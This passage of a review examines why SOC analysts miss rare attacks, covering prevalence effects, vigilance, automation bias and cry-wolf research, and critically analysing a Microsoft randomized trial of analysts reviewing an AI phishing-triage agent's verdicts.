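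Wolfe's group also used feedback to move the criterion back. They inserted short blocks in which targets were common and observers learned whether their answers were right. The observers became more willing to say "present" and stayed that way when targets became rare again. This is one argument for putting seeded cases, which are alerts with a known answer, into a working queue.

It is hard to say which of these conditions a SOC most resembles. Analysts usually never find out whether they were right to close an alert. An escalated alert is more likely to come back with an answer, usually that the activity was harmless, so analysts learn about their false alarms but not their misses. Kosovicheva and colleagues suspect that drivers are in a similar position because they notice when they brake for nothing, and that this slows their response to real hazards. The researchers tested only the reverse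 arrangement, telling participants only about their misses. The effect shrank, but participants still missed 25.6% of rare hazards, compared with 16.1% of common ones.

Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate how often SOC analysts miss rare attacks. But analysts have months or years to learn how rare attacks are, while the drivers had two sessions.

### Getting worse over a shift

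The vigilance decrement is a decline in attention over a long stretch of monotonous work. An analyst affected by it catches more attacks at 9 a.m. than at 4 p.m. from the same mix of alerts. The low-prevalence effect depends instead on how rare attacks are in the queue, and it can affect a rested analyst too. To separate the two, an experimenter has to compare detection at different hours with the same prevalence, and at different prevalences at the same hour.

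The two effects overlap in practice. Studies since the 1960s have found that people monitoring for signals do worse when signals are rare, and more recent work attributes at least some of the decline over time to people requiring more evidence before they report a signal. One difference is that telling people to try harder can reduce the vigilance decrement, whereas the warning to drivers had no measurable effect. Breaks and shorter shifts are sensible against tiredness, but there is no obvious reason they would change how much evidence a rested analyst requires.

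*The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) describes a simulated security console built to study the decline in vigilance. Earlier tasks of this kind belonged to the US Air Force, and civilian researchers couldn't easily get them. The new task uses three monitors. On the left one, for example, icons flicker from green to red to signal a possible breach, which the participant has to report to a senior analyst. Researchers can adjust how much information participants must hold in mind, how often new events appear and how clearly threats stand out.

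In one version, all of these settings stayed at their most difficult, and performance improved over time, which looks like an effect of practice. In the other version, the settings went from easiest to hardest, and performance declined. That decline is weak evidence of a vigilance decrement, because the task also got harder over time, and that alone may explain it.

The paper doesn't show that analysts get better over a real shift either. Watching icons for a change of colour is quite different from investigating a ticket.

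### Experiments with phishing emails

*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) reports the best-known security experiment on prevalence. Participants did simulated clerical work on 300 emails containing sensitive personal information, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer.

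When attacks made up 1% of the mail, each participant saw only three, so individual scores are weak evidence and the result depends on the group average. The attacks' success rate also can't show whether participants had become worse at telling attacks from ordinary mail or only wanted more evidence before reporting one. Response times suggest that participants weren't giving up early. Roden (2019) notes in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* that they were slowest, as well as least accurate, when attacks were rarest.

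Later phishing studies have produced conflicting results. *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) found that low prevalence can reduce sensitivity itself, unlike the usual result in visual search. But participants detected phishing at close to chance throughout, which makes it difficult to learn much about changes in their ability.

Wei's (2023) master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate the effect with a larger set of real emails. It found no significant differences in miss rate, criterion or sensitivity whether phishing made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the messages. A null result from one thesis isn't enough to refute Sawyer and Hancock, but the effect is less dependable in email than in visual search. There seems to be no replication from 2025 or 2026 that would settle the matter.

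### Experiments with network alarms

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, by Layman and Roden, comes closer to a SOC analyst's work. Volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, drawn from computing mailing lists, two security courses and the IT security office, acted as junior analysts. They judged alarms about "impossible travel", in which one user logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. A playbook gave typical travel times and advice on what to escalate. One group of 25 people judged 50 alarms, 25 of them attacks (50%). Another group of 26 judged 50 alarms, seven of them attacks (14%). Nobody received feedback during the main task, and the whole session took less than an hour.

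The volunteers escalated 78% of attacks on average when attacks were common and 69% when they were rarer. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the median rose slightly, from 83% to 86%. These results don't rule out a real drop, because missing one of seven attacks lowers a score by 14 percentage points, which makes the scores very noisy.

The clearest result was a drop in the median precision of the volunteers' escalations, from 80% to 33%. Precision fell mainly because attacks were rarer, as Bayes' rule predicts, and almost any reviewer would show the same drop. The paper treats it as worse performance by the volunteers, but the group averages imply that they escalated about 28% of harmless alarms in the 50% group and 23% in the 14% group, so they were no worse at dismissing harmless alarms when attacks were rarer.

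The volunteers also spent longer on each alarm when attacks were rarer (21.4 seconds compared with 15.6), so they weren't stopping early. Harmless alarms might take longer to check, or people who had seen few attacks might have been less sure what one looked like.

Roden's 2019 thesis appears to describe the same experiment with different numbers. Both accounts have 51 participants and a group in which 50% of alarms were false. In the other group, 96% of alarms were false according to the thesis and 86% according to the published paper. The thesis reports that participants caught nearly all the attacks, while the paper gives a median of 86% caught. In both accounts, people worked more slowly when attacks were rarer, with no clear loss of detection. It would be unwise to rely on anything more exact.

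In *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance* (2012), Dutt, Ahn and colleagues tested how the frequency of threats in training affects later detection. They trained 38 paid participants to recognise threats in a stream of network events, over ten rounds of 25 events. Threats made up 12% of events for 20 participants and 52% for the other 18. Everyone then took the same test, in which 32% of events were threats. Participants who had trained with common threats caught 81% of the test's threats, while those who had trained with rare threats caught 37%. The groups' false alarm rates were 8% and 4% respectively, which didn't differ significantly.

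The table shows how sensitivity (*d′*) and the criterion (*c*) changed in these two experiments and in the first road experiment. The values for the network experiments are rough estimates calculated from group averages.

| Condition | Targets caught | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road clips, 50% hazards | 82% | 9% | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Road clips, 4% hazards | 60% | 1% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
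| Travel alarms, 50% attacks | 78% | 28% | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Travel alarms, 14% attacks | 69% | 23% | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Trained with 52% threats | 81% | 8% | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Trained with 12% threats | 37% | 4% | 1.4 | 1.0 |

In driving, only the criterion, or how much evidence people demanded, changed much. With the travel alarms, neither the criterion nor sensitivity changed much, which is roughly consistent with the feedback research, because the participants received no feedback. Both changed in the training experiment, where participants trained on rare threats demanded more evidence and were worse at telling threats from other events.

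Sensitivity fell because participants trained on rare threats had fewer examples from which to learn what counted as a threat. A threat was any event that a user outside the company had started and that had also triggered an alert, but participants had to discover this rule themselves. They saw 30 threats during training in the 12% condition and 130 in the 52% condition. When Dutt and colleagues asked participants how they were deciding, those trained on rare threats more often mentioned the word "malicious" in an event's description, which was an unreliable sign. Their five leading strategies didn't include checking for an alert, which was half of the actual rule.

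A SOC can penalise misses more than needless escalations if analysts have only become more reluctant to escalate (a shift in criterion). If they have become worse at telling attacks from benign alerts (a loss of sensitivity), this penalty would mostly add false alarms, and they need to see more examples of attacks.

Dutt and colleagues recommend long training that includes many threats. They estimated that if threats made up only 4% of events, people trained with common threats would detect 76% of them, compared with 46% for people trained with rare threats. These figures are predictions from a statistical model fitted to the participants' earlier answers, not observed results. The predicted false alarm rate was also higher after training with common threats (16% compared with 4%), which could create a lot of extra work for analysts in a real queue.

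University researchers ran all of these email and network experiments, and the US Army Research Office funded the one on training. None of the participants were analysts working in their own SOC. They spent a short time on simplified tasks, where a mistake cost them a few cents or nothing.

### When an AI changes the prevalence

In the example queue, attacks make up 1.8% of the alerts the AI flags and about 0.01% of those it labels benign. If the low-prevalence effect carries over to SOCs, analysts should become more willing to judge a flagged alert to be an attack and less willing to judge the others that way. This is an inference, because none of the experiments above used an AI to sort a queue and then measured how people reviewed each part.

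Ordinary filtering already raises the prevalence of real incidents. Each day, the monitoring system at Roden's university flagged about 10,000 "notable behaviors" and raised about 100 alarms. Two to four of those behaviors were real incidents. If all the incidents were among the alarms, filtering raised their prevalence from 0.02–0.04% to 2–4%.

Even the flagged queue has few attacks by laboratory standards. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues collected had targets in 2–5% of trials, so a flagged queue at 1.8% is close to the range where observers become much stricter. The 0.01% rate among alerts called benign is far below that range. The lowest rate in the phishing and network experiments was 1%, about 100 times as high. Few laboratory studies of any kind go below 1%, because at 0.01% a participant would have to judge about 10,000 items to meet a single target.

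As automation removes attacks, people are likely to miss a larger share of the ones that remain. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox". Their experiment supports the claim that people miss a larger share of attacks when attacks are rarer, but they set the attack rate directly and didn't test a filter that caught some attacks and let others through.

The paradox is that filtering out attacks can raise the share of the remaining ones that people miss, even as the total number missed falls. Suppose 1,000 emails include 100 attacks, and readers miss them at the rates measured for road hazards. Without a filter, attacks make up 10% of the emails and readers miss about 37. A filter that removes 90 of the attacks leaves 10 among 910 emails, or about 1%. Readers then miss 57% of the remaining attacks, or about six. An organisation that judged the filter by its readers' miss rate alone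 would wrongly conclude that the filter had made it less safe.

This calculation assumes that the remaining attacks are no harder to spot than the ones the filter removed, which may well be false. Attacks that an AI calls benign probably look more like harmless activity than the attacks it catches do. If so, analysts reviewing benign verdicts would have lower sensitivity as well as a stricter criterion, and urging them to be more suspicious would mostly add false alarms. The training experiment also suggests that analysts who review only alerts the AI has called benign would have very little chance to learn what a missed attack looks like, because they would see almost none.

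## What happens when analysts approve a wrong AI verdict

Analysts who see a false-benign verdict can miss far more attacks than analysts who see no verdict. The best evidence is a randomised trial that Microsoft ran on its own phishing tool. Analysts missed 46% of the attacks that came with a false-benign verdict, compared with 17% for analysts who worked without the tool. False-malicious verdicts had no clear effect, but the trial was too small to rule one out.

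The trial doesn't show why analysts went along with the wrong verdicts, but older laboratory work helps with that question.

### Not looking at the evidence, or not believing it

An analyst may accept a wrong verdict because they never looked at the evidence against it, or because they read that evidence but gave it too little weight when it conflicted with the AI's verdict. On the SteamCleanup ticket, one analyst might never open the query result showing that no antivirus engine had flagged the server's IP address. Another might read it and still assume that the agent's verdict was right.

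*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on complacency and automation bias, which others had usually studied separately, and explains both through attention. Complacency appears when people have several things to do and their manual tasks compete with the automated one. An analyst with a full queue works under these conditions all day. Rechecking a report that is probably right leaves less time for the next ticket, so the analyst pays less attention to the raw evidence.

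In Skitka's flight-simulator research, students followed most of an automated aid's wrong instructions. Skitka also used written scenarios to find out whether people fail to look at the other evidence or see it and discount it. In one scenario, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing, and the students had to shut one of them down. They made this choice 18 times, and each question stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Skitka scored a choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges.

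The average was 0.01, so the students had no overall preference for the computer. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04 with 130 other students. Since students weighed the contrary evidence fairly when they saw it, Skitka concluded that the simulator errors came mainly from people not looking at such evidence.

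That conclusion is reasonable, but the scenarios made the evidence unusually easy to weigh. The contrary evidence was a plain statement with a reliability figure attached, while evidence in a SOC is often ambiguous. Detections by 17 of 95 antivirus engines can support either a malicious or a benign verdict, and an analyst who has already seen the AI's answer may well interpret them as supporting it.

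In the car and nuclear scenarios, one source called for action and the other for carrying on as normal. Students leaned towards the source calling for action, particularly when doing nothing could cause serious harm. If analysts share this preference, they should be fairly likely to overturn a benign verdict when they see clear evidence of an attack.

Analysts often won't see the error in the AI's report, because an agent that misses an attack may never have fetched the decisive log, as in the tests by Tsegai and colleagues. To find it, the analyst has to run a search that the agent didn't run.

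### Whose job it is to check

People may also check less because they feel checking is the tool's job. After the simulator sessions, Skitka asked the students whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly had followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more of the events it failed to announce (0.44). The students answered after making their errors, so some may have come up with this explanation only afterwards.

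As might be expected, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's text describes the reverse, that students who considered the aid reliable made fewer errors, but the question asked how often the aid was wrong.

A further experiment tested some obvious remedies on 144 students. Half of the crews had one member and half had two. In the two-person crews, both members were responsible for monitoring, but the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. Some crews learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction.

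Neither adding a second person nor changing the word on the screen made a significant difference. Crews followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Telling crews that they must verify, rather than that they could, didn't reliably help either (they followed an average of 3.31 and 3.84, respectively). Teaching people about the errors reduced the average to 2.59, or 43% of the wrong instructions, but had no effect on omission errors.

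This is a problem for a SOC that relies mainly on a written rule that analysts must check the AI's work. But the participants were students doing a simplified task for course credit. Skitka mentions a companion simulator study in which two-pilot crews made the same kinds of error, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

### How Microsoft tested wrong verdicts on analysts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the trial that comes closest to addressing this question. Bono works for Microsoft, and the trial tested a Microsoft product, an AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. The participants were 167 security analysts from outside the company. About a quarter had less than a year's experience, and about a third had more than three years.

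Each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or non-malicious and couldn't go back to change an answer. A folder for each email held screenshots, the message's code, a list of its links and safe copies of any attachments. Chance decided which of three groups an analyst joined:

- 52 controls saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- 56 analysts saw the agent's verdict on the main screen and could open its rationale in the folder. The emails that the agent called malicious came first.
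- 59 analysts saw the emails in that same order but didn't know that an AI had arranged them, and saw neither verdicts nor rationales.

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create wrong verdicts. To make a false-benign verdict, he took a real phishing email, reversed the agent's verdict and attached a rationale the agent had written for a similar harmless email. For example, a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 received the rationale for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He made ten false-benign verdicts this way and five false-malicious ones by the reverse method.

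Every queue contained four malicious and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts, plus two emails with planted errors, one harmless but marked malicious and one malicious but marked benign. Analysts in the verdict group knew in advance that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign ones were correct. Those figures matched the queue exactly (4 of 5 and 19 of 20), so these analysts didn't have to learn the agent's reliability from experience.

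Analysts earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email. Bono ranked them on points and on speed, multiplied the two rankings, and paid $85 to the top tenth. Analysts outside the top 30% received $35 if they had completed the task in good faith.

### What the verdicts changed

The table shows how often each group's answer matched the agent's verdict. The controls never saw the verdict, so their column shows how often analysts reach the same answer without seeing it.

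| Agent's verdict | Analysts shown verdicts | Controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, correct | 86% | 65% | 21 points (p = 0.009) |
| Benign, wrong | 46% | 17% | 29 points (p = 0.001) |
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% | 6 points (p = 0.367) |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% | 6 points (p = 0.568) |

Correct benign verdicts stopped analysts from flagging many harmless emails, but wrong ones led them to pass many phishing emails that they would probably have caught without help.

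False-benign verdicts seem to have misled analysts more than false-malicious ones did. Of the analysts shown a false-benign verdict, 46% accepted it, compared with 17% of controls who missed the same emails without seeing a verdict, so the verdict apparently added 29 percentage points. More analysts (54%) accepted a false-malicious verdict, but nearly half of the controls also called those harmless emails malicious, so the verdict may have added very little.

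Among the emails that the agent called benign, the controls had a signal detection sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.3 and a criterion (*c*) of about −0.3, which means that they were quick to call an email malicious. Analysts who saw the verdicts had a *d′* of about 1.2 and a *c* of about 0.5, so they were no better at telling phishing from ordinary email but demanded much more evidence before calling an email malicious. These figures are estimates from group averages.

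A rational reviewer should move in that direction after learning that a benign verdict is right 95% of the time. The trial's scoring also favoured acceptance. An analyst who accepted every verdict without opening a folder would have earned 35 of the 40 available points. Analysts with verdicts averaged about 33, and the control group averaged about 29. Speed counted too, so an analyst who accepted everything would have done very well unless Bono's checks for bad-faith answers caught it.

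Under the trial's scoring, analysts relied on the agent slightly too little. The 46% looks alarming because missing a real attack may do far more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. It's hard to say whether the analysts were careless or responding sensibly to the reward, and they might rely on the agent less in a job where a miss has serious consequences.

### The claim that analysts don't rubber-stamp

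Rubber-stamping means approving a verdict without checking the evidence that could overturn it. Bono writes in the abstract that analysts "were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". In the discussion, he drops the word "malicious" and says that analysts don't simply rubber-stamp the agent's verdicts. The results for benign verdicts don't support that broader claim, and Bono himself says that analysts were less diligent about emails that the agent called non-malicious.

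Even the narrower claim is weaker than it sounds, because it rests partly on the 6-point difference for false-malicious verdicts. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but each analyst saw only one such verdict, so the estimate is very imprecise, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 13 points below the controls to 25 points above them. The trial had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 27 points or more. Detecting a true difference of 6 points would have taken over 1,000 analysts in each group.

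The same imprecision makes it risky to say that analysts handle the two kinds of wrong verdict differently. The effect was 29 points for false-benign verdicts and 6 for false-malicious ones, but a rough test of the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. The false-benign effect is fairly well established, but false-malicious verdicts may also have an effect.

Bono's other argument is that analysts with verdicts spent 53% longer on malicious emails than controls did, which suggests they were investigating rather than accepting the verdicts without checking. But the published times are inconsistent and need interpreting. For analysts with verdicts, they are 2.8 seconds per malicious email and 1.8 per non-malicious email, but 50.5 seconds per email overall, which is too high to be an average of the two.

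The numbers fit if the first two are minutes per email and the last is minutes for the whole queue. Five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 minutes add up to 50 minutes. The same calculation for the controls gives 57.5 minutes, close to the published 56.9. So this is probably a labelling error, and the 53% may be sound.

The order of the emails could also explain the extra time. Analysts with verdicts saw four of their five malicious emails among the first five, when they were still getting used to the task. The controls' malicious emails were spread throughout the queue, so the controls had more practice by the time they saw them. The third group, which saw the emails in the same order as the analysts with verdicts but without the verdicts, would be a fairer comparison, but Bono gives times only for the other two groups.

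More time on malicious emails is also weak evidence of how analysts handled the emails where they made most of their serious mistakes. Analysts with verdicts spent about 24% less time on non-malicious emails, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.126). Bono doesn't report how long they spent on the planted false-benign cases or which files they opened. Without those records, the trial can't show whether analysts skipped the evidence or read it and discounted it.

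### How far to trust the 46%

Order may also have affected the miss rate. For analysts with verdicts, only one of the last 20 emails was malicious, and the low-prevalence effect could have made them less willing to call an email malicious even without a verdict. That effect is weak when people get no feedback, and Bono describes none during the task, so order alone is unlikely to explain all 29 points. Results for the third group would also help settle this, but the breakdown by verdict type omits that group.

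The 56 analysts shared only ten planted false-benign emails, so about five or six people in the verdict group saw each one. If two or three of those emails happened to suit their borrowed rationales particularly well, they could have raised the average considerably. The confidence intervals above allow for differences between analysts but not between emails, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The planted errors probably also differ from natural ones. Bono started with phishing emails that the agent had caught, but a real false-benign verdict involves one that the agent missed. People may miss such emails more often too. If so, both groups would miss more than they did in the trial. The effect of the planted rationales is harder to judge. Bono removed any obvious conflict between the rationale and the email, while a real agent's rationale might contain a specific false statement that an attentive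 analyst could catch.

Bono excluded 13 people who scored below 40%: three from the verdict group, four controls and six from the third group. He says this didn't affect the qualitative results. But the rule treats inattentive participants unequally. An analyst who accepted every verdict without checking it would get 23 of 25 emails right and stay in the data, while a control who paid as little attention could easily fall below the cut-off.

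The difference in experience between the two groups is a smaller concern, because it would explain only about one of the 29 points. Beginners made up 31% of the controls but 20% of the analysts with verdicts, and Bono found that beginners' detection rate was 8 to 9 points higher.

The main result is still plausible despite these problems. The effect is large, the groups were randomly assigned, and the finding is awkward for a company that wants analysts to trust its agent (although Bono uses it to argue for closing benign-labelled emails automatically). An independent replication with natural errors would still be very useful, since the estimate comes from one vendor, one product and one type of alert.

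### When relying on benign verdicts pays

The same shift that caused extra misses also prevented false alarms. Each queue held 19 harmless emails with correct benign verdicts and one attack with a false benign verdict. Analysts who saw the verdicts flagged the harmless emails at a rate 21 percentage points lower than controls did, which prevented about 4.0 false alarms per queue (19 × 0.21). The false verdict caused an average of 0.29 extra missed attacks per queue.

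The ratio of 4.0 to 0.29 is about 14, so relying on the benign verdicts as these analysts did was worthwhile only if a missed attack was less than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. In the trial's scoring, a miss counted four times as much as a false alarm, so the reliance was worthwhile. It would not be if a miss were 100 times as bad.

The break-even point depends heavily on how often benign verdicts are right. If *v* is that share, and the 21-point and 29-point differences stay the same, then

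break-even cost of a miss = (*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) × (0.21 ÷ 0.29)

| Situation | Benign verdicts that are right | Break-even, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trial queue | 95% | 14 |
| Same agent, with malicious emails as common as in Microsoft's sample | 97.3% | 26 |
| A queue with fewer errors | 99% | 72 |
| The example queue of 10,000 alerts | 99.99% | about 6,900 |

In the middle rows, only the mix of emails or the agent's accuracy changes. In the last row, attacks are so rare that an analyst who behaved like those in the trial would avoid almost 2,000 false alarms for every 0.29 extra missed attacks. Even a SOC that considered a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm would be better off.

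The last row shouldn't be taken literally, because analysts who know that benign verdicts are right 99.99% of the time may stop checking them altogether, and because network alerts differ from emails. The calculation also treats every miss as equally bad. But the formula does show that whether a behaviour is reckless or sensible can depend on the queue.

The break-even estimate of 14 false alarms is imprecise even for the trial. The confidence interval for the extra misses runs from about 12 to 46 points, which alone would put the break-even between 9 and 33 false alarms. Uncertainty about the number of false alarms avoided widens that range.

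It also doesn't cover the agent's malicious verdicts. Among the phishing emails that the agent flagged correctly, analysts who saw its verdicts caught 6 percentage points more than controls did. If that difference is real, it prevented about 0.24 misses per queue, nearly offsetting the 0.29 that false-benign verdicts caused. In total, analysts with verdicts missed about 0.94 malicious emails per queue and controls missed about 0.89, so the agent may have changed which attacks analysts missed more than how many.

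### Other studies of analysts with AI help

Few studies can confirm or contradict the Microsoft result. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says there is little research on how trust signals, such as confidence scores, affect analysts' decisions to escalate, particularly where a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

Any existing study can test whether analysts accept wrong AI verdicts only if it showed them some.

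The largest comparable experiment is *Beyond the Hype* (2025) by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. It compared analysts who used an AI investigation agent from Dropzone AI with analysts who worked manually. In its press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says it randomly assigned 148 participants to the two groups in July and August 2025. Everyone investigated two alerts, one about access to cloud storage and one about failed logins. Dropzone AI supported the project as a corporate member, but the association says the company had no influence on the content.

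The association reports that analysts with the agent were 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives figures that imply smaller accuracy gains. Accuracy was 97% with the agent and 86% without it on one alert, and 85% and 81% on the other, which are relative gains of about 13% and 5%. The larger figures may come from a different measure.

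None of these accounts includes a wrong answer from the agent, planted or natural. If the agent was right about both alerts, an analyst who copied its conclusions without reading anything would have been faster and more accurate than a careful analyst working alone. In that case, the results wouldn't show whether analysts checked the agent's conclusions thoroughly or approved them without checking. Calculating the over-reliance rate also requires at least one wrong verdict.

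Both groups of analysts rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale. Virtualization Review's article presents this as evidence against over-reliance, but a person can be as confident in a conclusion they copied as in one they checked. The study also used alerts that had already passed initial triage and that, in the report's words, needed people to "validate a malicious finding", so it doesn't cover the false-benign verdicts that caused the harm in Microsoft's trial.

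In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), participants worked through a simulated SOC queue of benign, malicious and misleading alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes wrong, and explained some of their decisions aloud. Not all of them were professional SOC analysts. Some gradually accepted more of the tool's recommendations, decided faster and called their later decisions "obvious". Others, who had noticed the tool's early mistakes, kept checking and overriding it even when it was right.

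The first pattern is what the attention account predicts, but the study can't show how often it leads to missed attacks. The reported results include no sample size, acceptance rates or significance tests. The study also compares people who met an early mistake with people who didn't, but Malamas and Koutras say that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order with the same behaviour from the tool, so everyone should have met the same early mistakes. Perhaps the groups differed in who noticed the mistakes, in which case people who were already more sceptical may have been more likely to notice them.

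Field studies in a real SOC would be more convincing, but they have their own difficulty. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that gathered evidence and drafted reports for analysts in a working SOC during the last four months of the project. The researchers first used it for their own triage until they were comfortable relying on it to close tickets. They then offered it to experienced analysts, who could choose whether to use it and always made the final decision.

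The researchers told these analysts to treat the companion's output as decision support, not as an authoritative judgment. That advice is sensible, but a very similar instruction to verify made no reliable difference to Skitka's students. Voluntary use also complicates any comparison, since analysts may have used the companion mostly for tickets where they expected it to do well.

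## Why analysts disregard correct alarms and verdicts

An analyst can also miss an attack by dismissing a correct verdict that activity is malicious. The usual explanation is the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have seen many false alarms respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them. In the laboratory, the effect is strong when people cannot check an alarm, largely disappears when they can, and partly returns when they can check but have too much else to do. An analyst who ignores correct alerts may therefore trust them but lack the time to deal with them.

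### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when a warning system raises an alarm, from reliance, which is staying passive when the system is silent. Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly for any use of automation, so this section calls Meyer's narrower sense "reliance on silence". An AI that labels every alert is never silent, but a benign verdict is much like silence because it indicates that the analyst doesn't need to act.

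False alarms should make analysts trust alarms less, while misses should make them trust the absence of an alarm less. If the AI in the example queue raised 1,000 false alarms instead of 500, the chance that a flagged alert was an attack would fall from 1.8% to 0.9%, but its benign verdicts would still be right 99.99% of the time. An analyst who tracked the accuracy of both kinds of verdict would have good reason to trust its malicious verdicts less without trusting its benign ones any less.

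Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people's compliance and reliance are independent. In the study, sponsored by the US Army, 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Three groups had an aid meant to alert them when the gauge left its safe range. Over 80 trials, the first group's aid made no errors, the second's raised 32 false alarms but missed no faults, and the third's missed 32 faults but raised no false alarms.

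| Aid | Response time when the aid correctly raised an alarm | Sensitivity (*d′*) to faults |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Misses only | 0.37 s | 2.61 |
| False alarms only | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| No aid | 0.91 s (comparable trials) | 3.03 |

When the aid missed faults, students didn't respond more slowly to its alarms, presumably because they knew that every alarm was real. When the aid gave false alarms, students responded about four times slower and were worse at detecting faults than students with no aid. Those who received false alarms still responded to 93% of true alarms, so they were mostly hesitating and rechecking the gauge rather than ignoring the aid.

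Dixon and colleagues measured how much students relied on the aid's silence by looking at their tracking errors before any alarm, when a student who trusted the aid could ignore the gauge. An aid that missed faults made tracking worse, as expected. An aid that gave false alarms made it at least as bad, even though it never missed a fault and students could safely rely on its silence. One explanation they offer is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people come to see the aid as generally unreliable.

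Other experiments, including those described next, found no such spillover, so Meyer's distinction is probably a good approximation. It implies that SOC analysts, who hear about their false alarms but seldom about their misses, learn to doubt malicious verdicts and accept benign ones. Both tendencies lead them to close alerts.

### Responding to only some of the alarms

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. A red light meant a container needed reworking, and a green light meant it was fine.

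In every group, the alarm system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. Only the share of faulty containers changed between groups, so 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. Students first practised on 100 containers with feedback and then learned exactly how often the system was wrong.

In the first experiment, 56 students had to decide whether to respond to alarms they could not check. When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, they responded to almost all of them. When 10% were true, they responded to about 16% in the second half of the session. That looks like probability matching, in which people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true.

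The students used very different strategies, which the average does not show. Of the 35 students for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all. Those with mixed responses responded somewhat more often than they would have if they had strictly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. When 30% of alarms were true, for example, they responded to 47%.

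Earlier studies summarised by Manzey and colleagues found more matching. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss and colleagues, 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were true. Most participants roughly matched their response rate to that percentage, and only about 10% settled on responding to all alarms or none. Getty and colleagues found in the same year that people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

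Matching is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes one alarm from another. If a share *q* of alarms is true and a person responds to a share *r* of them at random, the expected share of correct decisions is

*rq* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)

When 30% of alarms are true (*q* = 30%), an analyst who ignores every alarm is correct 70% of the time, while one who matches that rate by responding to a random 30% of alarms is correct 58% of the time. If misses do more harm than false alarms, responding to every alarm may be best, but responding to a random share of alarms is never better than both responding to all of them and ignoring all of them.

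In the example queue, an analyst who matched would investigate about 9 of the 509 flagged alerts. If the analyst chose those alerts at random, the chance of catching any of the nine attacks would be only about 15%. With no other evidence, the analyst should investigate all 509 if missing an attack is more than about 56 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, and none otherwise.

### When people can check

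Analysts usually do have other evidence, and so did the 80 new students in the second experiment. They could open an image that showed whether a container was really faulty. The check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do the arithmetic.

This almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Even when only 10% or 30% of alarms were true, students checked most of them, and just two of the 32 students in those groups ignored more than half in the second part of the session. But checking took time away from the other task. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, students completed an average of 60.5 supply orders, compared with 74.7 in the first experiment.

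The students also responded differently to two errors that were equally likely and carried the same penalty. When 90% of alarms were true, acting without checking would be wrong 10% of the time, and many students accepted that risk. When only 10% were true, ignoring an alarm without checking would also be wrong 10% of the time, but the students nearly always checked. People seem to be more comfortable with a mistaken action than with a mistaken failure to act, as Skitka's students were in the written scenarios.

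In a third experiment, Manzey and colleagues made each check take about 14 seconds, but this had little effect on how students responded to alarms. In a fourth experiment, adding another task had a much larger effect. Students with the least reliable alarms now ignored most of them, and three of these 12 students ignored more than 90%. When 30% of alarms were true, checking was still the most common response.

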